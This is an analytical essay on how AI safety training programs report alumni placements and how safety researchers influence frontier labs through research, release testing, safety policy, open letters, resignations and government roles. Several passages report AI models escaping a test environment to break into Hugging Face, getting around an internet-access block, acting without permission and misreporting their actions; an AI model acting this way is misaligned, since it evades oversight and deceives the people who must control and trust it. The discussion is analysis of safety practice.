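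A bigger gap is that Kairos doesn't say how many people it searched for. SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 participants in its latest round, and Pathfinder supports more than 100 university organizers each semester. Eighty people would be 10 percent of 800 but 5 percent of 1,600. Even 5 percent wouldn't necessarily be bad, because many of these participants are students who can't take a full-time job yet. But without the total, nobody can tell whether Kairos is getting better at this or only working with more people.

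### Shared databases and employers' records

Kairos is also building a database called Talent Commons, which would hold information about program participants and job applicants from many organizations. It is running a pilot with several groups in the United States that train or support people entering the field, and it plans to add many more soon. The database is mainly for recruiting. An organization with a vacancy could search for people whom other programs had trained or rated highly, which Kairos says happens too little today. Kairos also mentions that others could later build on the database to track the impact of programs.

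If that happens, several of the problems above would shrink. Each person would have one record, so two programs that trained the same person would share one placement instead of each counting it. Records would begin when someone applies or enrolls, which would supply the missing denominators. One definition of an AI safety job could apply to everyone.

The database would still lose track of some people. Kairos describes it as based on consent, with people able to see everything in their profile, add to it, or opt out at any time. These protections are sensible because hiring managers will read the profiles. But someone who has left AI safety no longer needs a tool for finding jobs in the field. She may opt out or stop updating her profile, and then she looks the same as someone who never replied to a survey. One fix would be to keep an anonymous entry for each person who opts out, so that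 she is still counted in the total.

The MATS team member who replied to Thomas-Walters suggested a related idea, a database of everyone working in AI safety that records how they entered the field. It would show which programs many current workers attended, but not a program's placement rate, because it would leave out participants who didn't go on to work in AI safety.

A lab that runs its own fellowship can check its payroll to see which fellows it hired, so its count of them should be accurate. When Anthropic was recruiting for cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it said that over 40 percent of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. It has also said that over 35 percent of past fellows joined full-time. Some fellows presumably turned their offers down, and the two figures may also cover different cohorts. Neither percentage shows which teams the new employees joined. Anthropic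 is much less specific about the other fellows, saying only that it has supported "many more" who went on to safety work at other organizations.

### What counts as working in AI safety

Even if a program could find all its alumni, it would still have to decide which of them to count. MATS, for example, published enough detail about its extension phase for readers to try several definitions of who counts. From April to July 2024, 36 fellows stayed on to do more research after the main program. MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them about five months after the extension ended.

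Eleven of the 18, or 61 percent, were working full-time on AI safety. Including another four who were doing some safety-related work would raise the share to 83 percent. Counting only jobs at established organizations would lower it to about 17 percent. MATS also reports that one person, or 6 percent, was at a technical safety organization. Any of these four figures could be an accurate headline. MATS led with 61 percent, which is a fair choice, but half the group is missing from the data, so the true figure could be anywhere from 31 to 81 percent.

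The biggest difference comes from independent researchers, who made up a third of the 18. Leaving them out of the survey of earlier cohorts would also reduce the 78 percent to 49. Some choose independent research because they have an idea that no employer would fund. Others do it while they look for a job, and most of the extension fellows who were considering it worried about how stable it would be. Independent researchers may well produce valuable work, but they aren't yet inside an organization whose decisions they could influence.

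Further training is another unclear case. Pivotal lists the Anthropic fellowship among the places where its alumni have gone on to work, and notes that others have started PhDs. ML4Good names MATS alongside the European Commission among the organizations where its alumni have found roles, though the MATS roles could be staff jobs. Getting an alumnus into a selective fellowship is a success for a bootcamp, but someone will have to count their outcome again when the fellowship ends.

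Capabilities work is harder to classify. In the 2024 survey, MATS alumni on safety teams at frontier labs generally put themselves under alignment and control, and some also ticked capabilities. Clay classified alumni from their profiles instead of their own answers. The two methods could easily produce different labels for an engineer who trains models at a lab and believes this work makes the models safer.

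Placement claims also depend on the verb a program uses. LASR Labs, a research fellowship in London, says that 90 percent of its alumni "have gone on to work" in AI safety or security, which, read literally, includes someone who left the field after four months. MATS describes its alumni as working in the field now, which is a stricter test. BlueDot Impact claims that 25 percent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters did not find a definition of an impactful role or the number of graduates the percentage is based on.

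### The published figures

The table below gives the main figures. Thomas-Walters quotes the ones for LASR Labs, Talos (which prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe) and BlueDot. She found the LASR figure only in recruitment posts and the Talos figure only in an appeal for donations.

| Program | Published figure | Where it comes from | Out of whom | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four cohorts | 78% working on alignment, including independent research | Alumni survey | 72 respondents out of about 157 alumni | Early to mid-2024 |
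| MATS, extension phase | 61% working full-time on AI safety | Follow-up survey and interviews | 18 of 36 fellows | Late 2024 |
| MATS, later claim | 80% working directly in AI safety or security | Recruitment notice | Alumni who finished before 2025 | For the summer 2026 cohort |
| Kairos | About 80 people in full-time roles | Automated search, checked by hand | Not given | 2026 |
| Anthropic Fellows | Over 40% received a full-time offer | Recruitment notice | Fellows in earlier cohorts | For cohorts starting May and July 2026 |
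| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Recruitment posts | Alumni | Quoted in 2026 |
| Talos | 70% | Appeal for donations | 58 of 83 alumni | Quoted in 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | BlueDot's own claim | Not given | Quoted in 2026 |
| Pivotal | Names of employers, but no rate | Recruitment post | 129 alumni | 2026 |
| ERA | 27 named alumni, but no rate | Program website | More than 200 fellows | Undated |
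| Clay, nine fellowships | About 80% still in AI safety | Search of LinkedIn profiles | 647 alumni and current fellows | Undated |

The programs are too different to rank by these numbers. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, while BlueDot runs introductory courses that many people take out of curiosity. If a quarter of BlueDot's graduates find good jobs in AI safety within six months, that might be more impressive than LASR's 90 percent, depending on what BlueDot counts as a graduate and a good job. Someone who drops out in week two may not be counted.

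Talos is the only program in the table that gives an exact count for a whole group of alumni, so its claim is easier to check than most. ERA and Pivotal give the total number of alumni and name some of the places they went. Pivotal lists DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, but not how many alumni have worked at either. ERA names 27 of its fellows, fewer than one in seven, and chose which ones to show.

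People also tend to lose track of whom a percentage covers when they repeat it. In one notice for summer 2026, MATS says that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. In another notice for the same program, MATS says that about 80 percent of alumni do, without the date restriction, a few lines after giving the total number of fellows as 446. That total includes everyone from 2025, and the 80 percent may not apply to them, so a reader who multiplies the two figures may get the wrong number, about 357 people.

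MATS has a good reason for leaving out recent graduates, since people need time to find a job. Three of the 18 extension fellows had no paid work or study five months after they finished, and some may have found a job a month later. The MATS team member who answered the audit said the program's most important results, such as new organizations and leading roles on safety teams, typically take 6 to 18 months. BlueDot's six-month figure would miss many results of that kind. So MATS's 80 percent and BlueDot's 25 percent differ partly because BlueDot measured outcomes much earlier.

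Surveying alumni later can also lower a program's placement rate, because some people leave the field. An engineer might join a safety nonprofit after her fellowship, lose her funding after a year and go back to her old industry. She would count as a success in a survey at 12 months and as a failure at 36. A single survey of all alumni mixes people at both stages, so the result depends on how fast the program has been growing. Clay lists retention after one, two and three years as a question his dataset could help answer. If programs reported the same intervals for every cohort, donors could at least see whether a program was improving.

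### How many reach a frontier lab

The published figures give very little information about how many alumni go on to frontier labs. When a reader asked MATS in 2024 what share of its alumni had gone to work at labs in any role, MATS replied that the survey was incomplete on this point and that it was separately researching where each person had ended up.

The small amount of evidence from the extension phase is discouraging. Most of the fellows wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Several had tried and failed, and at least one of those who had aimed for a lab was unemployed. One person did get a technical job at a frontier lab, but not in safety. The fellows had these results even though MATS had selected them twice, the second time partly on their mentors' endorsements, and had taken the cohort to visit Google DeepMind's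 London offices.

MATS has follow-up data on only 18 people, and its information about their plans came from an exit survey with 16 replies, mostly from fellows based in London. Many worried that they lacked the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs asked for, and some had visa problems. They had also been out of the program for only five months. A later cohort could do much better, especially because the labs have grown a lot since 2024.

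Anthropic's own fellows have done better, with more than a third joining the company. Anthropic had chosen them with possible jobs in mind and had watched them work for four months, advantages the MATS fellows lacked. It tells applicants that they should be interested in a full-time role there. Its program can be partly a long job interview, so its hiring rate isn't a guide to what an independent fellowship can achieve.

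When a commenter asked how many alumni work for frontier labs, Clay gave a rough estimate of 4.5 percent, or around 30 people. This excluded anyone explicitly on a safety team, so it left out the people the programs hope to place. He gave no number for the safety teams and no breakdown by company, but offered to look at the question again.

The 4.5 percent is still a useful warning that alumni "at a frontier lab" may not have safety jobs. If Clay is roughly right, about one in 22 of the alumni he found worked at one of these companies in a job that was not explicitly about safety. Some of them may work on security or policy, where they could do a lot of good. Others may be making the models more capable. Some donors would count an alum in that last group against a program, but a figure like Anthropic's 35 percent would not distinguish her from a colleague on the safety team.

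## What safety researchers can change inside a frontier lab

An alum who joins a safety team at a frontier lab still has to change what the company does. She can produce research that engineers build into the company's models, run tests that managers look at before a release, help write its safety policy, join colleagues in a public petition, or resign and explain why. The first three work only if her employer wants what she offers. Petitions and resignations could in principle move an unwilling employer, but she can't use them often.

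### Research that enters training or deployment

A safety method can reach a model only if it works at the scale the lab trains at, costs little enough to run, and is ready while engineers can still change their plans. Labs are also much more likely to adopt it if it improves the product.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) met all of these conditions. People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first to give answers the second scores highly. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the method could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. They were interested in it largely for safety reasons. Five years later OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, and raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter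 version trained this way to those of the original, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT came out later that year, trained by much the same method.

Leike had worked at FHI the year before the 2017 paper, so a former member of a safety research group helped change how labs train their models. It's harder to say how much of the change was due to him, since the paper had six authors and other researchers were already trying to learn goals from human preferences. Among people from training programs, the best example is still the Anthropic fellow whose method for blocking jailbreaks went into the company's safeguards.

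Researchers have a harder time getting a lab to adopt methods that make a model less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that a new model had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to choose between making the model more persistent and making sure it didn't take unsafe or unauthorized actions. Many customers would find it annoying if a safety method made the model stop and ask for permission more often.

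A safety researcher inside a lab depends on managers for computing power and for the survival of her team. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote afterward that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

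Later teams haven't been very stable either. In October 2024, OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. Joshua Achiam led another team, Mission Alignment, but no longer did by July 2026. Safety research at OpenAI continued, and several employees that summer had job titles that mentioned alignment, monitoring or "misalignment preparedness", but the titles don't show how much computing power they get. Someone who joined Superalignment for a four-year project would have seen it end within a year, and a program that had placed her there would probably still have counted her as a success.

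### Tests before a release

The engineer in the earlier example tested a model two weeks before its planned release, and her managers delayed the release. A test can lead to a delay only if it comes before the decision, measures something managers care about, and is reported to someone with the authority to stop the launch.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest real case. The company planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. In internal tests, the model had sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had done. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive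 Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which Jain apparently didn't name. The newspaper calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

The tests mattered, but OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. Its agents had broken into other organizations' systems over the summer, and a few days earlier it had paused some work on its most capable models after another agent got around a block on internet access. A company without those incidents might have shipped despite the same results. The faults were also a commercial problem, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. And OpenAI was giving up only an upgrade, since it could keep selling its main product, GPT-6 Astra.

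NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* credits researchers with flagging the behavior, but the press coverage names only Jain. It is unknown whether any of them came from a training program. If a former fellow wrote one of the two evaluations, her program may never find out, even though that would be a better result to report than any placement rate.

A bad test result doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after saying that the model had reached "critical" for cybersecurity, the top risk tier in the company's safety policy, though it limited who could use the model's full abilities. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute also found the model more likely than two earlier ones to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulation. Restricting access may well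 be a reasonable response to these results, but an evaluator who thought the company should hold the model back would have lost the argument.

Release tests also don't cover models that a lab never plans to release. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was a research prototype that OpenAI said was "never intended for public release" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), so there was no pending launch decision for anyone to block.

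For models like this, researchers who build monitoring may matter more than those who test the finished product. When an agent got onto the internet during training on September 20, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A researcher who shortened that delay would change what the lab does, even though she wouldn't change any release date.

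### Writing the safety policy

A researcher who helps write a lab's safety policy can influence decisions that managers make years later, including ones she never hears about. For example, she might set the level of model ability at which the company has to add safeguards. Her influence lasts only if nobody rewrites the policy and managers follow it even when that becomes expensive.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks from its models. The first version came out in 2023, and the idea owed a lot to METR, a nonprofit evaluator that was then promoting such policies to several labs. Anthropic committed not to go ahead with more capable models without adequate safeguards, which many people understood as a pledge to pause. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge.

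GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the company's two main reasons for changing the policy. The first is a collective action problem. The risk from AI depends on what every frontier developer does, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second is that the old policy gave the company a reason to understate its models' capabilities. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the staff making that decision would be under pressure to say it hadn't.

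The second reason is a good argument against badly designed thresholds, and anyone drafting a policy should take it seriously. The first is harder to accept as a reason for changing course in 2026, because competition between labs was just as obvious in 2023. A pledge to pause matters most when a lab has much to lose by pausing, which is also when a competitor is likely to be close behind. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But critics say employees had encouraged them to treat the policy as a firm promise. Anthropic (2026) says the new version adds measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, so outsiders may at least find it easier to see what the company decides.

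Holden Karnofsky came to Anthropic from the AI safety field and led the development of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. He had co-founded the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky argues that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better.

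Karnofsky used his influence to remove a rule that many other people worried about AI had wanted to keep. He was one of the most prominent safety-minded people in the labs, and he disagreed with the others about what safety required. Donors who pay to place such people in labs often assume that they will push for the same policies. When they disagree, an evaluator can't score the result as good or bad without first deciding who was right.

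### Pressure from staff

A lab would find it harder to overrule several hundred employees it can't quickly replace than to overrule one researcher. For staff pressure to work, enough employees have to act together, make a believable threat, and want something the company can give them. OpenAI's staff met these conditions in November 2023, when more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired. He returned within days, although the staff had not been asking the company to be more cautious.

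The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, had more signers and made a much milder demand. The signers wrote that labs could be close to automating AI research, that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask any company to slow down.

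akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
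| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. Some of the Google signers work outside DeepMind, for example in Google's cloud business, so DeepMind's share may be lower than 1.9 percent. The letter had also been public for only a day. Still, about nine in ten people at Anthropic hadn't signed, even though their chief executive had.

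The letter is hard to read as pressure on management, because employees who signed it were mostly supporting something their employers already said they wanted. Besides Dario Amodei, the senior signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. On June 4, almost two months before the letter, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

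Signers also disagreed about what they wanted, as The Decoder noted. In the comments published with their names, Leo Gao of OpenAI said that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained that the letter was still "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi would also have liked stronger language, but he thinks the careful wording allowed so many important people to sign.

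He is probably right about that, and the letter is good evidence that people who build AI are worried about its speed, but it is much weaker evidence that staff can make a lab give something up. An earlier letter did ask something of employers. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies not to use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from criticizing them over risks, and six of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that OpenAI was already facing criticism for dissolving one of its best-known safety teams. The 2026 letter may have drawn more signatures because people had become much more worried, but it is also easier to sign a petition when your boss has signed it.

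It is too early to say what the 2026 letter achieved. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on September 4, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on labs to work together to "pace the frontier", nearly the same phrase the letter used. Later that month, Altman and Amodei called for slower development. But the Hugging Face break-in had become public a week before the letter, and it frightened politicians and executives independently of the letter. The break-in may have caused both the letter and the later calls to slow down.

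Some signers, including Leike, who was once at FHI, had come from safety research groups. The list gives each signer's employer and sometimes a job title, but not how they got into the field. Training programs could compare the 867 names in the saved copy with their alumni records. A high count of alumni would be hard to interpret without knowing how many others at the same companies chose not to sign.

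### Resigning in public

A researcher who resigns in protest loses her access, her salary and most of her influence over colleagues, but she can speak more freely and may get far more attention than she had as an employee. Whether anything changes depends on how much she knows, whether people believe her, and whether someone with power over the lab acts.

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the AI industry. He worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race toward AI systems that improve themselves. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

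Jacob Coxon was believable partly because leaving cost him money. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. But four months gave him little time to learn how the company makes decisions, and he told an interviewer that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. The public therefore learned more from his resignation about the fears of people inside the labs than about anything the labs had done wrong.

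Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger had worked at MIRI, a safety research group, before joining Anthropic, where he used his senior position to say something his employer probably didn't welcome. He did so without resigning, though a junior researcher might not feel as free to speak.

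The political response was quick but limited. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had called for AI safeguards before, so the resignation may have affected his timing more than his views. No public evidence shows that Anthropic or OpenAI changed a decision because of the resignation.

Coxon's job was to help make models more capable. He wasn't on a safety team, and nothing in the coverage connects him with a training program, though Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* places his exit in a string of resignations by "safety-focused researchers". A lab loses a little speed when someone like him leaves, but when a safety researcher leaves, it loses someone who might have caught the next problem and may hire someone less worried. Coxon had signed "Pacing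 the Frontier" six weeks before he quit, so he did try a gentler method first. In his farewell posts he urged other lab researchers to "call for different conditions", which would require most of them to stay.

Researchers can also resign and continue their work at a competitor, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024. His public criticism of OpenAI didn't bring back the Superalignment team. If Anthropic gave his work more support, he may have done more by changing employers than by speaking out.

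### Could safety researchers speed up AI development?

Even if alumni influence labs, they could make things worse by helping the labs move faster. Some may drift into capabilities work. Others may stay in safety but develop techniques that make products easier to sell. Respected researchers may also make a lab look more responsible than it is, which could help it recruit staff and avoid regulation.

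Drift is the easiest of these to observe, though the evidence is poor. Clay roughly estimates that 4.5 percent of alumni work at labs outside explicit safety teams, but this doesn't show how many of them work on capabilities. Participants in early MATS cohorts reportedly joked that they would have to work on capabilities if they couldn't find a safety job. A program that trains more people than the safety field can employ leaves them with technical skills that the labs will pay for.

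Credibility is much harder to measure. A worried applicant may choose Anthropic over a university because people she admires work there, and a legislator may trust a lab that employs well-known safety researchers. But the same researchers can damage their employer's reputation, as Hubinger's remarks probably did. The effect depends on what they are willing to say in public, which a training program can't control.

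The argument about useful techniques is the most troubling of the three because it applies even to alumni who do exactly what their program hoped. A commenter on the Kairos funding announcement imagined that AI progress at its current speed requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and that high salaries attract plenty of people to capabilities work. The commenter asked whether a program that trains equal numbers of each would speed up progress or slow it down.

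How much a safety researcher affects the speed of progress depends on which kind of researcher is scarce. If labs need capabilities and safety researchers in a fixed ratio of nine to one, the speed of progress is proportional to the smaller of C/9 and S, where C is the number of capabilities researchers available and S is the number of safety researchers.

Suppose there are 9,000 capabilities researchers but only 800 safety researchers, and each safety researcher can support nine capabilities researchers. That leaves 1,800 capabilities researchers with nothing useful to do. A program then trains 100 more of each. The new capabilities researchers join the surplus, but the new safety researchers let labs put 900 idle people to work, which speeds up progress by 12.5 percent. The ratio of safety work to capabilities work in the labs stays the same, and dangerous models arrive sooner.

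Now suppose there are 1,200 safety researchers. Labs need only 1,000 of them to keep 9,000 capabilities researchers busy, so adding another 100 doesn't affect the speed. The 100 new capabilities researchers still increase it by about 1.1 percent. A program that trained only safety researchers would not change the speed, and its alumni could work on problems that aren't holding up any product.

Real labs don't need a fixed ratio, because they can move a capabilities engineer onto a safety problem for a month or accept a less reliable product. If 10 percent more safety researchers would make progress about 1 percent faster, adding 100 to the original 800 would speed it up by a little over 1 percent instead of 12.5 percent. The commenter's worry would still hold, but the benefits of better safety work would outweigh such a small effect.

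A shortage of safety work seems to have held up at least one OpenAI product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was otherwise nearly ready, but OpenAI couldn't release it because it exceeded its authority and misreported its actions. A researcher who fixed those faults would make the model safer and also let OpenAI release it. The objection that safety work speeds up releases is therefore strongest at labs that hold back models that fail safety tests, because a lab that ignores failed tests would release the model without the fix.

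Junior safety researchers don't seem to be scarce, since hardly any of the MATS extension fellows who hoped to join a frontier lab got in. If labs turn away trained applicants, training another hundred beginners is unlikely to speed the labs up. Experienced researchers who could fix a model like Astra may be much scarcer. A program aimed at senior people would then have more influence on safety but also a greater risk of accelerating development.

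### Replies to the speed objection

Someone who runs a university AI safety group replied to the commenter that safety is more neglected than capabilities, so accidentally training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worth it. They added that the actual ratio is much better than that. If a field had 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, adding ten of each would increase capabilities work by about 1 percent and safety work by 10 percent.

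This is a good reply to the concern about drift, but the commenter rightly objected that it didn't address his example, which doesn't depend on anybody drifting. If labs are short of safety researchers, the neglect of safety makes each additional researcher speed up progress more.

The same organizer said that Kairos screens strongly for applicants who care about making AI go well and helps them think about whether to work at a lab at all. Screening should reduce drift too, at least in the first few years after a program. But it can't prevent a sincere researcher from inventing something that makes a dangerous product easier to sell. The commenter wanted a robust program to encourage people to leave if they thought they were making matters worse, and he doubted that the field had a good record of doing this. Coxon left of his own accord, so his case doesn't show that such encouragement works.

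Another defense is that labs would go ahead anyway. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause, and "Pacing the Frontier" also says that competition discourages any one company from slowing down. If labs will build the next model with or without adequate safeguards, a shortage of safety researchers doesn't hold them back, and it's better to have more such researchers inside. But the argument deserves some suspicion because every lab can make it about the others, and Coxon warned that companies use an excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify moving faster.

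This defense can conflict with supporters' other arguments for sending people to labs. If a lab would release the model whatever its evaluators found, those evaluators have little influence over releases. Safety researchers might still influence some decisions but not others, since a company might delay a product for a month but refuse to give up its place in the race. The researchers could then make individual releases safer but do little about the overall speed of development.

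That may be fine if progress on technical safety is the bottleneck to a good outcome. The commenter thought political work might matter more, in which case better safety techniques could make things worse by letting labs advance before governments are ready. A program could respond by sending more of its people into policy, and Kairos supports some policy work.

### The dispute over human feedback

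RLHF is the main historical test of the speed objection, because safety researchers helped develop it and it then helped turn language models into popular products. Critics argue that it brought forward ChatGPT and the rush of investment that followed. In their view, safety researchers solved a problem that was holding the labs back commercially but barely addressed the harder problem of controlling systems smarter than people.

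Christiano defended the research on RLHF in 2023. He thought it had sped up progress only a little, because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, would have worked nearly as well. He also argued that if RLHF had been held back, people would have underestimated what models could do, and there would have been a more sudden jump when somebody used it later. And he thought researchers needed to get basic alignment methods working before they could make progress on more difficult ones.

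If he is right in his first argument that imitation would have worked nearly as well, RLHF probably didn't make those early models much safer than they would have been without it, and most of its safety value has to come from the research that built on it. That value is real if later methods for supervising more capable models depended on the experience, but it's hard to measure.

Both sides accept that RLHF made chatbots more useful, but they still disagree about how many months it saved the labs and what researchers learned in exchange. To work out the time saved, someone would have to estimate when OpenAI or a competitor would have launched a popular chatbot using only the simpler methods. A safety researcher choosing a project today has to make the same kind of guess whenever her method would also make an AI agent easier to sell.

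## Moves into government safety institutes and policy roles

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind before he started work in April 2024 at Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In *Why I joined AISI*, he writes that technical safety work in a lab makes AI safer but also speeds up its development. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were right in many cases, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

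He also expected to have more influence in government, because few senior researchers do technical work close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted thought the institute was the better choice. He was writing on the institute's website to attract applicants, so he had little reason to dwell on the drawbacks. The speed objection still partly applies to the institute, since its testers also help companies fix models they want to release.

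### What early staff can do in a new public body

When Irving was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on, since other people were already running the evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He now spends most of his time on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. A researcher who joins a lab with thousands of employees will rarely have this much freedom to choose what to work on.

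Early staff also bring technical skill that the civil service lacks. The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants. In June, only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, according to the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to join. The taskforce credits him with having "materially influenced" Britain's investment in AI safety. This praise comes from colleagues, but it is plausible, because the only official who can check a company's claim that its model is safe has a lot of influence over what ministers believe.

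Contacts at the labs matter because the companies gave the taskforce access to their models voluntarily. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, its chair, Ian Hogarth, learned that AI researchers had been telling people they knew to join, and that others had been using their goodwill with company leaders to promote its work. Such friendships also create conflicts of interest, which are harder to manage in a team of 20 because there may be nobody without ties to the labs to review what a tester writes.

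### Who pays and who directs the work

People enter government on quite different terms, and a program that reports "government placements" may be adding them together.

| Type of post | Who usually pays | Who directs the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent or fixed-term job | The government | The government | Geoffrey Irving at the UK institute |
| Secondment | The home employer, though the host may repay it | The host | Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, from a nonprofit to the UK taskforce |
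| Outside-funded fellowship | A nonprofit, using donations | The host office | Horizon and TechCongress fellows in the US Congress |
| Advisory post | The government, or nobody | The adviser, but officials can ignore the advice | Paul Christiano on the UK taskforce's advisory board |

Employees have the most time and access, and they usually answer to only one employer. But Yarin Gal kept his professorship at Oxford when he became a research director at the taskforce, which probably helped the taskforce recruit him.

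Siddarth and Huang ran the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for the public to influence technology, and came to help develop tests of AI's effects on society. Governments can also second staff to each other. Britain agreed in 2024 to create secondment routes with Canada's institute, and DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a 2026 agreement that makes staff exchanges with Australia's institute possible. Secondees from another government's institute pose less of a conflict of interest than those from a lab, because they have no commercial employer to return to.

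The Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress are American nonprofits that place people with technical knowledge in government. They pay their fellows a stipend, so a congressional office that hosts a fellow doesn't have to pay her. The fellow takes instructions from the office but depends on the nonprofit for her income and perhaps for help finding her next job.

An adviser has the least control over what happens but can advise while running another organization, which creates its own conflicts of interest. Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board as co-founder of the Alignment Research Center. In the same report, the taskforce announced a partnership with ARC Evals, the center's testing project, which later became METR. Very few groups could do this kind of testing in 2023, so the taskforce might well have picked ARC Evals without him. It also said all its appointments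 would follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy. But outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether Christiano stayed out of the decision.

### How the UK institute recruited

Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023 and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million, according to its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Even with this money, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its second progress report, that October, that its hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. The taskforce couldn't match the labs' pay or prestige, so it tried to "compete on mission".

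The first recruits included people from DeepMind and Microsoft and from three safety groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 years in June to 50 in early September, 150 in late October and 168 by January 2024. It shows how quickly Hogarth could recruit, but it doesn't measure whether ministers read the researchers' work.

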